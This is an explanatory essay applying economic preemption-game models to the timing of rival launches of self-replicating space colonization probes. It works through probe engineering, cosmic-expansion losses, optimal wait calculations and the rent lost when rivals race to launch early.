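# Preemption timing games applied to the launch of space colonization probes

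## What a race to launch probes is, and the terms needed to analyse it

A race to launch space colonization probes is a situation in which two or more actors can each build spacecraft that copy themselves from local material, and each wants to claim stars and galaxies before the others do. The actors might be states, companies or AI systems. Nobody can build such a probe yet. People who study the long-term future consider this race because AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress decades of technological progress into a few years, after which more than one actor might be able to launch.

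Suppose two such actors each have a design that would probably work, and each expects to have a better one next year. Without a rival, either would wait, since little would be lost by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay on the engineering of intergalactic settlement, puts the loss at around one galaxy a year, out of the one to ten billion that probes could reach. The pressure to hurry comes from the other actor, because one that waits for the better design while the other launches may arrive to find the territory taken. So each has a reason to launch slightly before the other, and both may end up sending probes that neither thinks are ready. Economists call this a preemption game, meaning one in which each player chooses when to act and gains by acting just before a rival.

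### What a probe does, and the energy it takes to send one

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work through the engineering of such probes. They distinguish the replicator, which copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rockets that bring it to a halt. A fixed launcher in the home system accelerates the probe, so it carries fuel only for braking. On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, sets out solar collectors and builds more of itself from the rock. It then surrounds the star with collectors and uses their power to launch a second wave at the other stars of the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators could claim nearly every star within reach.

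Their model replicator weighs 30 grams. They defend this low figure by comparing it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a very conservative 1980 design. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill has the probe carry an AI and very small general-purpose robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The array matters for a race because radio signals travel faster than any probe, so an actor that launched with unfinished plans could send better ones later, provided the probe still accepts them.

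A hastily designed probe can fail in many ways. It has to withstand its launch, keep its electronics working for up to billions of years, survive dust grains that hit with the energy of explosives, find its target and stop there. Then it has to build an industry from nothing while still following its original instructions. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* allows for 100 or 1,000 probes per target galaxy to cover the heavy losses expected.

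Energy seems unlikely to delay anyone for long. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a swarm of collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy to launch the 30-gram replicator to every galaxy within range in 24 minutes to six hours, depending on the type of rocket. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. *Preliminary Notes* assumes trillions of launches of 50-tonne probes, which would take 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years, equivalent to its full output for a few years. With the 500-ton replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg's times rise to between about 750 and 11,400 years. The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of several billion, and nearly all of the difference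 comes from the mass of the probes and the number each target needs.

These amounts are small only for an actor that has already built on the scale of a star. The Sun's output in one minute equals about forty million years of humanity's present energy use, and Armstrong and Sandberg would build their collectors by taking apart Mercury, which they think automated machinery could do in 31 years. A single one-kilogram probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries far less energy, about 5.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, or roughly eight hours of world energy use, not counting braking fuel and losses in the launcher. An actor could have enough energy to make a few claims long before it had enough to make all of them, so a race for the nearest stars might begin well before a race for the galaxies.

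### Why a first claim might last

There is little point in reaching a star first if a latecomer can easily take it. MacAskill's essay gives the main argument that early claims would last, based on defence-dominance, a term from international relations for conditions in which holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. In the past such conditions never lasted, because people invented ways round defences such as castles and trenches. But if defence has the advantage once a civilization has discovered nearly everything it ever will, that advantage may last, because few inventions remain that could end it. If star systems are easy to defend in this sense, and people allocate them on a "finders keepers" basis, then whichever groups are most powerful during early settlement will hold essentially all resources indefinitely. Owners might later trade stars or give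 them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

MacAskill is writing about how power persists, not about launch dates, but his argument has a consequence for them. An actor that is ahead for only a few years could turn that lead into a permanent share of the universe, and its rival knows this too.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that star systems favour the defender, which MacAskill presents only as plausible. In a 2026 talk for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin gave physical reasons to believe it, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. If an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy fires a laser at the Milky Way, the information used to aim it will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. A projectile can steer, but at 90% of the speed of light it gives the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and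 the defender only has to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, which makes it easy to see. Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a relatively brief "cosmic land grab" will determine who owns what in the long run.

That is decent evidence about two mature civilizations, each spread through its own galaxy and prepared for war, but much weaker evidence about a close finish. Wiblin allows that an attacker could do serious damage to an early civilization with everything clustered around a few predictable points, and a probe that landed a year ago is in that position. If the rival's probe arrives ten years later, the owner may have little more than some collectors and a half-dismantled asteroid to defend. Between neighbouring stars, the attacker's information is also only years old. First claims look fairly safe when the winner arrives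 centuries ahead, but much less safe when it arrives just ahead, as it would tend to in a tight race.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report on how fast a technologically mature species could settle the universe, defends the same assumption differently. An owner who can convert matter into energy can threaten to burn its resources rather than surrender them. The invader would then have spent resources on the invasion and gained nothing. Sandberg notes that the threat does not deter an invader who wants something other than resources, such as the owner's destruction.

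### The two assumptions

Every result that a preemption model gives about probe launches depends on two assumptions:

- Whoever makes a claim keeps it.
- Nobody has allocated the territory beforehand.

Without secure claims, launching early gives an actor only temporary possession of territory. The actor might do better to wait, build something stronger and take the territory by force. A world without secure claims might be worse than one with a launch race, but analysing it requires a different model.

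Allocating galaxies in advance would remove the advantage of launching first, provided each actor could rely on the other to respect the division. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that anyone could enforce property rights against colonists who travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His doubt applies most strongly at a distant frontier, but two actors who both launch from the solar system are at most light-hours apart and could watch each other's launchers. The assumption that no allocation exists is reasonable for now. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the world is not yet seriously considering how to divide resources beyond the solar system, although a few people have begun to propose ways of doing it.

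### A race for blackberries

The economic terms are easier to learn from a smaller race. Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, know of a blackberry patch on common land. If they leave the fruit until it ripens on 1 September, the whole patch is worth £100. Whoever goes first picks the best four-fifths of the bushes. Ana goes in the middle of August, when the berries sell for half their ripe price, and gets £40. Ben lets the remaining fifth ripen and gets £20.

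Ana, who acts first, is the leader, and Ben is the follower. The prize is the £100 that the patch could have yielded. The first-mover share, written *s*, is the fraction of the prize that goes to whoever moves first, here 0.8. Nobody planted the bushes, so what the neighbours earn beyond the value of their time is rent, which is income from getting hold of something scarce rather than from making something. Together they collected only £60, and the missing £40 is rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value through the competition to get it. If they had also paid lookouts to watch the patch at night, the wages would count as dissipation too.

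Ben will notice that Ana did twice as well as he did, and next year he will want to go before her.

For probes, the prize is the value of all the stars and galaxies that the actors could claim. Setting it to 1 expresses every loss as a fraction of the prize. Ripeness becomes probe quality, *q*(*t*), the fraction of a claim's full value that a probe launched at date *t* secures. Quality covers the probe's speed, its chance of survival and the goals it carries, so a probe that arrives safely but builds the wrong thing has low quality. Ana's £40 is *s* × *q* = 0.8 × 0.5 of the prize, and the leader's payoff in a launch race would be calculated the same way.

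The first-mover share is harder to determine for probes than for blackberries, because a claim begins when a probe arrives, and the first probe to leave may not be the first to arrive. Sandberg calculated that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. By the same formula, making up a year over ten light-years requires travelling at 99% of the speed of light instead of 90%. As long as probes are still getting faster, a year's head start therefore matters a lot in a race to the nearest stars and hardly at all in a race to remote galaxies. Once both sides have reached the top speed that dust and radiation allow, the later probe can no longer catch up, so the launch date matters again at any distance. Sandberg expects launching to become something of a gamble at that point, with each side hoping that its own probe survives and the rival's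 does not. He thinks this could lead groups to send probes with a fairly high probability of failure.

### What there is to estimate

The no-rival launch date, *t*\*, maximizes the value of the prize when nobody is competing for it. For the blackberries, it is 1 September. The preemption date, *T*, is the earliest date at which launching first is worth as much as launching second. Ana's mid-August trip was still later than *T*, because going first was worth £40 and going second only £20, so the neighbours still had a reason to go even earlier.

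Analysing the race means estimating how much earlier launches happen, how much worse the probes are as a result, and how much of the prize is lost. The gap between *T* and *t*\* measures how much earlier launches happen, and the fall in *q* between those dates measures the damage to the probes. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine the damage, which also depends on how fast designs are improving. If they improve slowly, a race could bring launches forward by a century and do little harm. If AI is compressing a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, launching even one year early could mean giving up ten ordinary years of improvement. The lost part of the prize includes whatever poor probes fail to secure and the energy and material that rivals use trying to beat each other.

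### Where the ideas come from

Economists came to the problem by studying innovation. Yoram Barzel argued in 1968 that firms competing to be first would introduce innovations too early, and by 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had modelled two rivals timing the adoption of a new technology. Their model applies most directly to probes. Robin Hanson applied economic theory to interstellar colonization in 1998 with a model in which the first seed to land on an empty "oasis" gets it and competition selects for the fastest colonists. His essay *The Great Filter* also suggests that colonists may send ever faster and riskier probes "for a chance at being the first" to reach virgin territory. In 2018 Sandberg asked what happens when two groups from the same species set out from the same place, and found that the group with more resources wins everywhere unless the other surprises it. Discussions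 in 2025 and 2026 placed the race much closer to the present. MacAskill argued that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to drive explosive technological progress, and a 2026 Forethought podcast discussed how first-mover advantages in industrializing the solar system might shape a bargain between the United States and China. Hanson's model predicts how colonists behave at a long-expanding frontier, and Sandberg's compares speeds and resources, but neither solves for when two rivals at home would launch.

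## Finding the best launch date when there is no rival

A launch is too early only if a later date would have been better. Ana picked her blackberries too early because they would have been worth twice as much on 1 September, but if the fruit had been about to rot, picking it in August might have been well timed. For a launch, the natural date to compare against is the no-rival launch date, *t*\*. Finding it means weighing how much another year of work would improve the probes against how much another year of delay would put out of their reach.

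### What waiting gains

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and finds the system already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) called this problem an incentive trap, in which travellers have a reason to stay at home as long as ships keep improving. His "wait calculation" gives the time at which they no longer have that reason.

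A trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, takes 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. In an example that Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes from Kennedy's paper, the available speed doubles every century. At that rate, waiting one year shortens the trip by about 83 years, but each further year of waiting saves less. The wait and the trip together are shortest when one more year of waiting saves exactly one year of travel. Kennedy put that moment about 635 years away, with a trip of 145 years, in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces. He gives the growth rate there as 1.4% a year, but the two figures fit a speed that grows at half that rate, which is equivalent to doubling every century. A later ship will overtake one that leaves much before the best date, and a ship that leaves after that date will arrive later than one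 that leaves on it.

If speed grows by a fraction *g* each year, waiting a year shortens the trip by *g* times its length. Waiting therefore stops making the probe arrive earlier once the trip is down to 1/*g* years.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated the growth rate *g* from historical top speeds. These grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years, from about a metre per second for an 1804 steam locomotive to 17 kilometres per second for the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, nobody should wait once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Speed can't keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller let the probe's kinetic energy grow instead and solved the problem again. The best time to leave for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, is when probes reach 19.6% of the speed of light. For the star 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years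 away, it is when they reach 57%. For very distant targets, the best speed approaches the speed of light.

Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate change such results dramatically, but the general pattern is less sensitive than the dates. Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, assumed that speed rises by a fixed amount each century, not a fixed percentage, starting from Voyager 2's 15 kilometres per second. Under this assumption, the first probe to reach one of the nearest stars leaves about 2,730 years into the programme. For a star about 100 light-years away, it leaves after 14,000 years. Under both kinds of growth, the first probe to leave is far from the first to arrive, and the best launch date moves later as the target gets farther away.

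Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that if everyone waits for better engines, nobody builds the worse ones from which engineers learn. This is a good objection to doing nothing, but a civilization can build and test prototypes without committing its main fleet. Kennedy noted that leaving earlier may be better if growth turns out slower than expected. A planner who is unsure how long progress will last should launch somewhat sooner than the formula suggests.

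Kennedy and Heller minimize the date of arrival. An actor with no rival has less reason to care about that date, since nobody will take the star while the probe is on its way. It should care more about how much its probes eventually claim. Speed also increases that amount, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anything can travel. A probe that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light would, and so reaches an eighth of the volume.

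Better braking rockets could bring large gains of this kind. Stuart Armstrong's post *To reduce astronomical waste* puts the practical top speed at 50% of the speed of light for probes that brake with fission rockets, 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter. Judging by the volume of space each could reach, a fleet that brakes with fusion would claim only about half as many galaxies as one that brakes with antimatter.

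### What waiting costs

The most commonly discussed drawback of delaying a launch is that cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that everything a signal sent today could ever reach lies within 16.5 billion light-years, and that this radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. The volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by roughly one part in five billion a year, so about three of the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies are lost each year.

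| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

The proportions hardly change for slower probes, down to about 2% of the speed of light. On these figures, it would be worth waiting more than a billion years to replace fusion braking with antimatter braking, if the work took that long.

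Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss from delay should guide the decision, however large the absolute loss. An improvement of one part in five billion in the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what the civilization builds would justify a year's delay. For speed, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed.

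Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements agree with this to within about 10%, but they don't rule out a changing density. If dark energy grows stronger, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilization would have less time. If the acceleration instead fades enough, delaying the launch would not put any galaxy permanently out of reach.

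Stars also burn while nobody is using them. Armstrong thinks this matters little, because most of a star's energy is in its mass and an advanced civilization could extract that energy by other means, such as feeding matter to black holes. Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. But a civilization that could not use such methods and had to rely on starlight would lose about one ten-billionth of a Sun-like star's lifetime supply with each year of delay, which is the same order of magnitude as the loss from expansion.

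Waiting may lose far more to catastrophe than to cosmic expansion. If a civilization runs a 0.1% risk each year of destroying itself before launch, the expected loss from that risk is five million times the loss from cosmic expansion. But the risk is a reason to launch early only to the extent that launching would end it. Ord points out that independent settlements across many stars would make a civilization more robust, so launching might end the risk from a war or pandemic on Earth. It would not end the risk from a flaw in the civilization's own plans, because the probes would carry those plans with them. Going slowly may also make the period before launch safer, in which case part of the supposed loss from waiting is a benefit.

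Some actors are also impatient. Centauri Dreams notes that people tend to regard a researcher's working life as the longest acceptable mission, and one of its readers commented that deciding to launch after his own death would feel to him the same as deciding to do nothing. In a model, impatience has the same effect as a yearly loss. An actor that values next year's returns 1% less than this year's would launch early even without a rival, so competition would not be the cause of its early launch. It would also have little interest in galaxies, because at that discount rate anything a thousand years away keeps less than a twenty-thousandth of its value.

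### Calculating the date

A simple model puts the gain and the cost together. Let *t* be the number of years since the actor could first build a probe that works at all, and let probe quality be

*q*(*t*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, with *k* = 0.5 a year.

With *k* = 0.5, quality starts at zero, passes one half after about 17 months, and reaches 92% after five years and 99.3% after ten. Each year of work removes about 39% of the design's remaining flaws. Nobody has measured *k*, and the value 0.5 is an assumption representing very fast research. The curve's shape, with quick early progress, slow late progress and a ceiling, is also an assumption.

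Meanwhile a fraction δ of the prize disappears each year, which leaves *e*<sup>−δ*t*</sup> of it. With the whole prize set to 1, a launch at date *t* is worth

*V*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>) × *e*<sup>−δ*t*</sup>.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting adds as much as it destroys:

*k* *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> = δ (1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>).

On the left is the rate at which quality is still improving. On the right is the yearly loss, applied to the quality already achieved. Rearranging gives *e*<sup>*kt*</sup> = 1 + *k*/δ, and so

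*t*\* = ln(1 + *k*/δ) / *k*.

For a round loss of one part in a billion a year, *t*\* is about 40 years. With Ord's figure of one part in five billion it is about 43 years, by which time some 130 galaxies have slipped away. Larger losses bring the date forward:

| Yearly loss, δ | What could cause a loss of this size | *t*\* (years) | Quality at launch | Share of the prize secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
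| 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | Cosmic expansion, from Ord | 43.3 | almost 100% | over 99.99999% |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | Round figure for cosmic loss | 40.1 | almost 100% | over 99.99999% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe | 12.4 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 1% yearly risk, or impatience | 7.9 | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.1 | A very dangerous period before launch | 3.6 | 83.3% | 58.2% |

The best launch date, *t*\*, changes slowly with δ because it depends on the logarithm of δ. When δ is small, a tenfold increase makes *t*\* only 4.6 years earlier. Uncertainty about dark energy therefore has little effect on the date, but the risk of catastrophe can shift it considerably because plausible values of that risk are millions of times larger than the cosmic loss.

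The pace of research has a stronger effect. If *k* is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so that designs improve ten times more slowly, *t*\* is about 387 years with Ord's loss rate. If *k* is 0.005, it is about 3,400 years. Converting this benchmark into a calendar date requires an estimate of how fast probe design will improve, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

The launch date does not have to be close to the optimum, *t*\* = 43 years. With Ord's loss rate, a launch at any time from year 20 to about year 250,000 secures all but one twenty-thousandth of the prize. The value of launching climbs steeply in the first few years, levels off, and then declines so slowly that an actor with no rival could spend a hundred thousand years checking its work and lose almost nothing. Launching at year 10, 33 years before *t*\*, loses about 0.7% of the prize, while launching at year 1 loses 61%.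 A race therefore damages the probes badly only if it pushes the launch into the first few years.

### When a head start counts

In the benchmark, one actor chooses between an early launch and a late one. If different actors make the two launches, the same comparison shows when leaving first is an advantage. Kennedy wrote in a comment on Centauri Dreams that his calculation might be crucial in a race between groups to colonize a particular world. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013) treats the departure date as a significant risk for any mission and competition between missions as inevitable.

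Sandberg gives the condition in its simplest form. A probe that leaves now at speed *v*<sub>1</sub> covers a distance *L* in a time *L*/*v*<sub>1</sub>. One that leaves after a delay *d* at the higher speed *v*<sub>2</sub> arrives at *d* + *L*/*v*<sub>2</sub>. The later probe gets there first if

*L* (1/*v*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*v*<sub>2</sub>) > *d*.

A probe takes about a billion years to travel a billion light-years, so one that flies faster by one part in a billion saves a year, enough to make up for launching a year later.

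The same condition gives the longest head start that a given improvement in speed can overcome. The figures below ignore cosmic expansion, so the last row is approximate.

| Distance to target | From 80% to 99% of light speed | From 99% to 99.9% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 2.4 years | 33 days |
| 100,000 light-years (roughly the width of the Milky Way) | 24,000 years | 910 years |
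| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 600,000 years | 23,000 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 240 million years | 9 million years |

Sandberg thinks rational competitors might wait until their technology is mature, because a faster probe can overcome a lead this long. Launch order would then matter again, provided both sides' probes had nearly the same top speed.

An earlier probe keeps its lead only if the later one travels at nearly the same speed or slower, and the margin shrinks with distance. A one-year lead to a star ten light-years away is safe if the speeds agree to within a few per cent, but for a galaxy a billion light-years away they must agree to one part in a billion. Physics probably does not impose so uniform a limit, because the limits from dust and radiation depend on the probe's design. Sandberg calculated that a one-metre cube would heat to the melting point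 of iron at a speed that works out at 99.66% of the speed of light, while a needle-shaped probe a metre long could reach about 99.995%. Over a billion light-years, the needle could leave three million years after the cube and still arrive first. Even if two identical probes both travel at 99% of the speed of light, the later one could make up a year over that distance with about six parts in a hundred million more kinetic energy. The rule that mature technology makes launch order decisive is therefore convincing for nearby stars, but for remote galaxies it holds only if rivals' probes are almost exactly alike.

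One reader of Armstrong's post objected that an actor who waits for a faster design before launching to distant galaxies may find the space around it already taken by others, who could block its probes or stop it from launching them. Sandberg's condition assumes that no one will interfere in this way.

Nearby stars can also supply the resources for faster probes. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, and they arrive after 240 years. Its competitor's probes can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take about 360 years. If the competitor first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it reaches the target after 214 years. It has to spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources.

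Sandberg thinks going to neighbouring stars first makes sense even without competition. A solitary actor would then have a different best launch date for each kind of target, and might send its first probes to neighbouring stars well before its probes to other galaxies were ready. If there is a rival, a short lead matters most at the neighbouring stars, and whoever takes them gains an advantage in everything beyond them.

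## Solving the race between two equal rivals

If two actors can send equally fast probes to the same nearby stars, neither can safely wait until the date it would choose without a rival. Each actor's best launch date depends on the other's. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) solved a problem of this kind for two firms deciding when to buy a new technology.

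### The model

The two firms are identical. Each can buy the technology once, can't undo the purchase, and sees immediately when the other has bought. The price keeps falling, so each firm has a reason to wait, but a firm that has the technology earns more while its rival lacks it, partly by taking the rival's customers. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of such models, states that firms have an incentive to race when buying raises the first firm's profits by more than it later raises the second's.

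A firm's payoff depends on its role and on the date *t* of the first purchase:

- *L*(*t*) is the payoff to leading. The leader pays a high early price, has the technology to itself until the follower buys, and shares the market after that.
- *F*(*t*) is the payoff to following. The follower earns less at first but buys when the price is low.
- *M*(*t*) is the payoff to each firm if both buy at *t*. Both pay the early price and neither gets a period alone.

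The solution starts with the follower and works backwards. Once one firm has bought, the other has nobody left to race, so it waits until further falls in price would no longer make up for the profits it loses by waiting. The leader can work out that date in advance, so both firms know what leading and following are worth on any day.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, illustrate the two-firm case with a technology that costs 20,000 at the start and gets about a fifth cheaper each year. A firm earns 440 a year while it alone has the technology, and each firm earns 300 a year once both have it. The interest rate is 10%. A firm that was sure of going first would buy after 11.4 years, and the other would buy after 13 years. In present value, the leader would make 611 and the follower 577. Whichever firm expected to go second would therefore do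 better to buy slightly before the other. The race ends with the first purchase after 10.1 years, and each firm makes 577.

### Why each side undercuts the other

When the model is applied to probes, rising probe quality replaces the falling price. The leader launches at date *t* and gets *s* × *q*(*t*), its share of the prize multiplied by the quality of its probes. The follower waits until it can launch a nearly perfect probe and gets 1 − *s*. If both launch at date *t*, they split the prize equally and each gets *q*(*t*)/2. In the example below, the actors are Red and Blue, the first-mover share *s* is 0.6, and quality follows the same curve as before, with *k* = 0.5 a year.

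| Date of first launch (years) | Probe quality | Leading pays | Following pays | Launching together pays each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Suppose Blue plans to launch in year 10. Red gets 0.40 if it lets Blue go first, but almost 0.60 if it launches the day before. Blue can foresee this and will plan to launch before Red does, which Red can also foresee. The same reasoning rules out a first launch in year 5 or year 3, because on each of those dates the leader still gets more than the follower.

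It stops at 2.2 years, the preemption date *T*. Launching earlier would yield less than 0.40, so Red would rather let Blue go first with a bad probe and follow later with a good one. Waiting past 2.2 years is no better, because Blue would then gain by launching immediately. All of this happens in the planning, so an observer would see only one launch after about two years and another decades later, when the follower's probes were ready.

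The leader ends up with 60% of the territory but secures only two-thirds of the value there, while the follower secures nearly all the value of its 40%. Each role is therefore worth 0.40, a result called rent equalization. If one role were worth more, the player in the other role would take it by moving slightly earlier. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, point out that the leader in such a race acts when it is indifferent between leading and following, which is earlier than the best time for it to lead.

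For Ana and Ben, whose first-mover share was 0.8, the race would end on the day the blackberries sell for a quarter of their ripe price. The leader would get four-fifths of £25, or £20, and the follower would also get £20 by waiting. The other £60 of the £100 ripe price would be lost.

### The preemption date and the loss

At the preemption date, leading and following pay the same:

*s* × *q*(*T*) = 1 − *s*, so *q*(*T*) = (1 − *s*)/*s*.

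With the quality curve *q*(*t*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, the date is

*T* = ln(*s*/(2*s* − 1)) / *k*.

Each player ends with 1 − *s*, so together they have 2(1 − *s*) of a prize worth 1. The share lost is

1 − 2(1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1.

The value the race destroys also equals the difference between the shares the leader and the follower would have received if both had launched perfect probes.

| First-mover share, *s* | Preemption date, *T* | Quality at first launch | Each player's payoff | Share of the prize lost |
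|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6.5 years | 96% | 0.49 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2.2 years | 67% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 25% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 years (12 weeks) | 11% | 0.10 | 80% |

With a share of 0.51, the first launch happens almost 37 years earlier than it would without a rival (year 43), but only 2% of the prize is lost. With a share of 0.6, the launch happens about four years earlier still, and 20% of the prize is lost.

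The speed of research, *k*, affects the preemption date but not the loss. If designs improved ten times more slowly, the date for a share of 0.6 would move from 2.2 years to 22, but the probes would still be at two-thirds of full quality and the race would still destroy 20% of the prize. The formula doesn't depend on the exact shape of the quality curve either, as long as quality rises smoothly from nothing to nearly 100% before cosmic expansion or other yearly losses matter. An estimate of the loss therefore depends almost entirely on the first-mover share.

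### What the follower can count on

The loss formula makes two assumptions about the follower, and changing either one alters the answer a good deal.

The analysis so far assumes that the follower can wait for a better probe. Suppose instead that the leader keeps launching and will take the follower's share too unless the follower launches within a year. The follower then also has to use a mediocre probe, which makes following less attractive and the race fiercer. For a first-mover share of 0.6, the preemption date falls from 2.2 years to 1.2, and the loss rises from 20% to 47%. If the follower has to respond immediately, leading is better than following at every date, because both sides use equally bad probes and the leader gets more territory. The race then leads to a launch as soon as any design works, even if the first-mover share is only 0.51.

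*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) in which the follower gets very little. According to the paper, a state loses its sovereignty if its rival successfully deploys such a system, so even the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either side from racing. The follower in a launch race is better off than the follower in this one if the leader can't quickly take everything.

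The other assumption is that whatever the leader's bad probes fail to secure is lost to everyone. This is reasonable for a probe that arrives and builds the wrong thing, since it would defend the star as firmly as a good one. But a probe that hits a dust grain on the way leaves its target free, and the follower can claim it. If the follower can pick up a fraction φ of the leader's failures, the loss becomes

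(2*s* − 1) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

With a first-mover share of 0.6 and half the failures recoverable, the first launch comes after three years and the loss is about 7% instead of 20%. If all failures are recoverable, the race still brings the first launch forward, to 3.6 years, but causes no loss. A race that produces fragile probes is therefore much less harmful than one that produces sturdy probes with bad instructions.

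### When the dates are fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, had already studied two firms in the same position. In her model, neither firm buys sooner to preempt the other, because both must choose their dates at the outset and keep to them. Hoppe compares this to neither firm ever learning what the other has done. One firm buys early and earns more than the firm that buys later.

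The later firm accepts being second because its rival will keep to its date whatever happens. Buying a week before the rival would bring only a week of extra profits, at a higher price. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, by contrast, a firm that sees its rival buy first waits until the price has fallen further. Buying a week early can therefore bring years without competition, which makes the higher price worth paying.

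If a longer lead secured more territory, rivals could avoid a launch race by each committing to a timetable, as Reinganum's result might suggest. In the launch example, however, a lead of one day wins the same share as a lead of ten years, so each side gains by launching just before its rival, even if the rival can't change its date. No pair of fixed dates is stable, so each side has to choose its date at random. For a first-mover share of 0.6, the earliest date either would choose is still 2.2 years, and each has an even chance of choosing one before 3.2 years. On average each gets 0.40, the same as in the open race, and the loss is still 20%.

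### Waiting together

Fudenberg and Tirole also found a more hopeful outcome, in which both firms wait and buy together at a late date. This can happen if the gain from preemption is small enough. In *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, Steg (2016) states that buying together must pay at least as much as the most a leader could earn by buying earlier. Several joint dates may meet this condition, and the firms can settle on any of them.

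Waiting together can be attractive to firms because it protects their existing profits. Until one of them buys, both keep earning as before while the price falls. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler assume that a rival's purchase does not affect what a firm earns before it buys, and in their model the late joint purchase disappears. Two actors who have not launched are in a similar position, since neither has income from the stars that the other could take away. Mason and Weeds find that even when joint adoption is possible, it happens less often than it would if the firms cooperated.

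For probes, a plan to launch together at date *J* survives only if, for every earlier date *t*,

*s* × *q*(*t*) ≤ *q*(*J*)/2.

A lasting first-mover advantage of any size violates this condition. Suppose the first-mover share is 0.51, and Red and Blue plan a joint launch in year 43, when their probes will be nearly perfect. Keeping to the plan gives each 0.50, but from about year eight onwards, either would get more by launching alone. Moving the joint launch to year eight doesn't help, because either could launch a day earlier and still win 51% of the prize with probes that are almost as good. The plan therefore fails, and the first launch comes at 6.5 years. Waiting together is very fragile, but when the advantage is this small, its failure destroys only 2% of the prize.

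The reaction lag is the time between one actor's launch and the earliest launch a rival can make in response. A short lag can reduce the first-mover advantage. If Blue can respond before Red's head start secures anything lasting, the first-mover share is one half. Launching early then gives Red the same territory with worse probes, so Red waits.

How short the lag must be depends on how much the leader can launch before its rival responds. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicators could all leave within six hours, so a rival that needed a day to respond would reach every target too late unless its probes were faster. The 50-tonne probes in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* would take a few thousand years to launch, so a day's head start would cover about a millionth of them, and the follower could still get almost half the prize.

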